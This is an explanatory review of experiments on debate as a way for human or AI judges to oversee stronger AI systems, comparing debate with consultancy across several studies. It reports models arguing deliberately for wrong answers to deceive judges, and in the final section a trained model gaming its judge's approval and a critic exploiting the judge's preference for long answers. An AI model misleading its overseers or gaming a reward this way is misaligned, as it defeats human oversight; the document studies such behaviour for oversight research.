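The data are compatible with a large benefit from debate and with almost none. The reported figures correspond to 130 correct judgments in 154 debates and 71 in 96 consultancies. A simple calculation from these counts gives a gap of about 10 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from roughly 0 to 21. If one more debate had ended in a wrong answer, the p-value would have risen to about 0.06. In a talk a year later, *Empirical Progress on Debate*, Michael (2024) still treated the result as a reason to use debate for hard tasks once AI systems argue well enough, but cautioned that it came from only one domain.

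That calculation treats every session as independent, but the same people judged many sessions, and some judges were better than others. The researchers therefore also used a mixed-effects model, which can separate the effect of the format from differences between judges. The difference between formats was still statistically significant, but only barely (p = 0.0487). Using the model, they estimated that a typical judge would be right about 86% of the time in debate and 75% in consultancy.

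The model does not correct for timing. By June the participants had plenty of practice at debate and were still learning how to question a consultant, which may have exaggerated debate's advantage. But they had also gained general judging experience, which should have helped them in the consultancies.

Some of the judges were members of the research team, and two of these, Michael and another author, were right in all 36 of the human debates they judged. The other judges were right in 94 of 118 debates, or 80%. This figure is not directly comparable with the 74% for consultancy, which still includes any consultancies that the two authors judged. The two authors did not know the correct answers, so they could not have favoured debate just by wanting it to succeed, but they may have had more reason than the hired students to read carefully. From these results, the other author guessed that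 more careful judges could raise debate accuracy to at least 90%.

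## Why did the results differ, and what have later experiments shown?

The 2023 study changed several features of the earlier designs at once, so its result alone does not show which change made debate useful.

| | One-round study (2022) | Two-round study (2022) | 2023 study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access to the story | Full text for 90 seconds | Full text for up to five minutes per judgment | Only the debaters' quotes |
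| Rounds | One | Two | Until the judge stopped (2.7 on average) |
| Judge's questions | None | None | After every round |
| Compared with | Text alone, or text with snippets | Text with snippets | Questioning one expert |

Michael and colleagues suggest three reasons why debate helped in their study and not in the earlier ones. Their debates had no fixed end, so a debater always had to expect another round in which the opponent could expose a lie. Judges could ask the debaters to clear up whatever confused them. The judges also could not see the story, so they had to rely on the debaters. In contrast, the 2022 judges could skim the text and may have learned enough from it to pay little attention to the arguments.

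Michael and colleagues write that both earlier studies limited judges' access to the text to 90 seconds, but judges in the two-round study had up to ten minutes in total. Those judges could therefore learn far more without help than they could have in 90 seconds, which makes access to the text a more plausible explanation for that study's result.

### Evidence alone or a single adviser

The 2022 study tested whether arguments help a judge who already has quotes for both answers, while the 2023 study tested whether two opposing debaters help a judge more than one adviser does. Debaters in 2023 supplied quotes and arguments together, and no judges saw only the quotes. The findings therefore don't contradict each other. Two debaters may give a judge better evidence than one adviser does, even if their arguments add nothing to that evidence.

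Khan and colleagues ran the missing comparison in 2024, using the language model GPT-4 Turbo as both debater and judge and hiding the story from the judge. The judge was most accurate with quotes alone, less accurate with quotes and arguments, and least accurate with arguments alone. Their explanation is that the dishonest debater can mislead more easily in free prose, while a verbatim quote has to come from the story. They kept the arguments in their main experiments because people find it unnatural to judge quotes alone.

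This is the same pattern as in 2022, even though the judge could not read the story. The choice of comparison therefore probably explains part of the apparent disagreement between the NYU studies. However, a person might learn less from a few disconnected quotes than a language model does, and Khan and colleagues did not test this condition with human judges.

### Is consultancy a fair comparison?

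Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025) argue in *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms* that when debate beats consultancy, it shows little more than that judges do better when they hear both sides than when they hear only one, which is wrong half the time. They credit the point to Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), who call consultancy a weak baseline in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* but still use it.

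Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues propose measuring how much an adviser gains by being honest, which they call the agent score difference:

ASD = log p(true) − log p(false).

Here p(true) is the probability that the judge gives the answer the adviser argues for when that answer is true, and p(false) is the same probability when it is false. If p(true) is 0.8 and p(false) is 0.6, the difference is log 0.8 − log 0.6, or about 0.29. The two probabilities need not add up to 1, because they come from separate sessions.

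A judge like this favours the adviser's answer both times and so is right only half the time, yet the adviser still does better by telling the truth. Judge accuracy can also be misleadingly high. If an adviser chooses which answer to defend and usually picks the right one, a judge who believes everything will usually be right too, but the adviser gains nothing from honesty and the score difference is zero.

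We can roughly estimate this measure for the 2023 study by replacing the probabilities judges stated with how often they chose each answer. Judges chose an honest consultant's answer about 88% of the time and a dishonest consultant's 40% of the time, a difference of about 0.79 on this measure. In debates, they chose the honest side's answer 84% of the time and the dishonest side's 16%, a difference of about 1.66. Debate therefore rewarded honesty more on this measure too. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues found the same ordering in a small experiment with 100 school mathematics problems and a language model as judge.

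Michael and colleagues defend consultancy as a worst case of training on human approval. Such training may accidentally teach a model to mislead people, and consultancy produces that behaviour deliberately. Because the consultant argues for the wrong answer half the time, a judge can't score well simply by trusting the consultant.

This defence works if the question is whether an opponent protects a judge from a persuasive liar. It does not show that debate is better than consulting an adviser who is usually right, or than presenting both sides in a way that takes fewer resources.

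To study an adviser who is usually right, Kenton and colleagues let the consultant choose which answer to defend. On questions about a text hidden from the judge, the consultant chose correctly 88% of the time, and the language models acting as judges were more accurate with this consultant than with a debate in which one side had the same choice. But the judges accepted the consultant's answer about as readily when it was wrong as when it was right. In debates, they caught many more of the wrong choices but also rejected some correct ones. The better format therefore depends on how often the adviser is wrong and how much harm its errors do.

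### Hearing both sides without rebuttal

Arnesen and colleagues separated the benefit of hearing both sides from the benefit of rebuttal. They trained a small language model to argue about QuALITY questions. For the judge, they trained a version of GPT-4 Turbo on human judgments from earlier experiments. The judge saw only the parts of the story that the debaters quoted.

The researchers also tried two formats between debate and ordinary consultancy. In both, two consultants defended opposite answers without seeing each other's speeches. In one format, the judge read the two consultancies together. In the other, the consultancies were judged separately and the researchers averaged the results. They called a question hard if the debating model picked the wrong answer when free to choose, and about a third of the questions were hard by this definition.

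| Format | Hard questions | Easy questions |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | 65.7% | 82.5% |
| Two consultancies read together | 62.0% | 82.2% |
| Two consultancies judged separately | 59.3% | 79.2% |
| One consultancy | 56.7% | 73.5% |

Debate was 9 percentage points better than one consultancy on both easy and hard questions. Showing the judge two independent consultancies together closed almost the whole gap on easy questions and reduced it to 3.7 points on hard ones. Most of debate's advantage in this experiment therefore came from the judge hearing a case for each answer, so the objection to consultancy is largely right here.

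Even the remaining 3.7 points may not come from rebuttal. Arnesen and colleagues also trained models for one-round debates, in which neither side can answer the other, and the judge was just as accurate as with two rounds. The researchers suggest that training against an opponent improves the speeches themselves. During training, the debating model came to quote almost twice as much of the story, while the consultant quoted less and repeated itself more.

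The language model was small, with only eight billion parameters, and its rebuttals may have been too weak to help anyone. Skilled people can give stronger rebuttals. In the 2023 debate about the Russian spy, for example, the judge abandoned the wrong answer after the honest debater used a later scene to counter the opponent's evidence.

### Length and questions

Debates of one and two rounds gave equal results, which suggests that length does not explain the 2023 result. Other experiments support this. Kenton and colleagues cut debates from three rounds to one without a significant effect on accuracy. Khan and colleagues ran debates of up to six rounds with model judges. Accuracy was highest after one or two rounds, and a weaker judge became clearly less accurate as the debate went on.

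However, all of these experiments fixed the number of rounds in advance, so the dishonest side always had a last speech that nobody could answer. Comparing fixed lengths therefore does not test Michael and colleagues' argument that the possibility of another round keeps debaters honest. It shows only that extra rounds by themselves do little for language models.

Khan and colleagues tested the effect of the judge's questions more directly. People judged debates between language models, either with the chance to comment and ask questions after each round or from a finished transcript. Accuracy was the same either way, which surprised the researchers, who had expected judges to steer the debate towards whatever they were unsure about. Questions may be more useful when the debaters are people, who may better understand what a judge is asking for. Still, the judge's questions no longer look like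 a strong explanation for the difference between the 2022 and 2023 results.

### Hiding the text

The remaining possible explanation is the judge's access to the story. Khan and colleagues kept the 2023 arrangement but replaced the human debaters with GPT-4 Turbo, which wrote 16 versions of each speech so that another model could select the most persuasive. Human judges were right 88% of the time after a debate, 78% after consultancy and 60% when they saw only the question and the two answers. The ten-point gap between debate and consultancy matches the one in 2023. The researchers selected 21 of 30 judges for how well they agreed with one another and explained their decisions, so ordinary judges might be less accurate.

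The 28-point gain over unaided judges shows that debate can pass on information from a text the judge cannot see, but not that it helps a judge who already has the information. Kenton and colleagues examined this with nine sets of questions, using Gemini 1.5 Pro as the debaters and various language models as judges. On three sets, the judge could not see the source text. Debate usually beat answering without the text, but every judge did better when it could read the text and answer without a debate.

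On five other question sets, covering mathematics, logic and general knowledge, the judge and debaters had the same information, and judges did not consistently do better with debate than when answering directly. GPT-3.5 improved slightly as a judge, Gemini 1.0 Pro showed no significant difference, and the weakest and strongest judges did better without debate. The strongest judge was the same model as the debaters, so the debaters were no more capable than the judge.

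These results fit the NYU studies well. Debate helped when judges depended on the debaters for facts and did little when they could get the facts themselves. But the questions without a hidden text also covered different subjects, so the hidden text may not be the only reason for the difference. Elasky and colleagues later found that debate can help without hidden information. On programming and logic puzzles that the judge could see in full, adding a critic improved judgments in three of five pairings of models. In those three, the critic was better than the judge at recognising wrong answers, and the judge checked the critic's claims instead of summarising them.

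In 2024, researchers at NYU tried to test debate with judges who understood much less than the debaters. They asked people who could not program to decide which of two outputs a piece of code would produce, with help from language models acting as debaters or consultants. They ran two pilots, each with five judges, ten debates and ten consultancies, then abandoned the project in that form.

The models argued for wrong answers too poorly for the test to be valid. One consultant, unable to justify a wrong answer about a function that counts sentences, appealed to the function's "metaphorical" meaning. On harder problems, the models made too many mistakes whichever answer they defended. The researchers did not regard this as evidence against debate, because judges already did well with consultants and there was little successful deception for an opponent to correct.

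### Judges with beliefs of their own

The NYU experiments, which used stories, also did not show how debate works on people who already have an opinion. Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, recruited 34 people with mainstream views about COVID-19 and 34 sceptics. Participants judged factual claims about the disease before and after three rounds in which GPT-4o acted either as two debaters or as one consultant arguing for an assigned answer. There were 448 sessions of each kind.

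Judges' accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% after debate and fell from 61.4% to 60.0% after consultancy, so debate's lead was not just due to a weak comparison. Among judges with mainstream views, the final gap was 15.2 points. Many of them gave up correct answers under pressure from a consultant, switching from right to wrong in 22.9% of consultancies, compared with 8.6% of debates. Among sceptics, the gap was only 4.7 points and was not statistically significant, although their accuracy rose from 62.0% to 69.0% after debate.

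In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) studied a different kind of prior belief, the expectation that an AI system is probably right. They told 192 participants that a language model was correct most of the time, and gave each of them four difficult questions on law, medicine and the grammar of an invented language. The model's own answer was right on three of the four. All participants could question the model, and half of them first read its arguments for both possible answers.

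Reading both arguments produced no significant overall gain. Participants who read them scored 73% and the others 69%, while simply accepting the model's answers would have scored 75%. Those who saw both arguments did better on the questions that the model got wrong, apparently because they deferred to it less. Recchia and colleagues had not planned this analysis in advance, so the finding needs to be replicated. The format was also closer to the one-round study of 2022 than to a full debate, since neither argument answered the other.

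Carro and colleagues published a larger set of experiments in October 2026, with 507 human judgments across five conditions. The topics were scientific and technological developments that most people know little about, such as mirror life, and about half the judges began with a mistaken general belief about their topic. Claude Opus 4.5 argued both sides. In the main debate condition, accuracy rose from 41.3% before the debate to 57.6% after it (p = 0.028). In consultancy, accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

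The 92 judges in the debate condition began below the 50% expected from guessing, so some of their improvement could have come from reconsidering a bad first guess. The final scores for debate and consultancy were about nine points apart, which is not a significant difference with groups of this size. Still, the direction of the result agrees with the COVID-19 study, and the judges had no hidden source text to recover.

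Language models had mixed results as judges. Without any instructions about what to believe, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4% after reading debates. Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, which was just short of statistical significance, and Gemma 3 4B, a much smaller model, fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. Experiments that use models in place of human judges may therefore be a poor guide to how people would respond.

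### Debate as a training signal

Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, used debate to train a model on mathematics problems, with a weaker model as the judge. Without a critic, the model learned to win approval for wrong answers. Training it against a critic kept the judge reliable for longer and raised the model's peak accuracy from 72.6% to 74.7%. The researchers had to limit critiques to 150 words because, in early trials without a limit, the critic won almost every time by exploiting the judge's preference for long answers.
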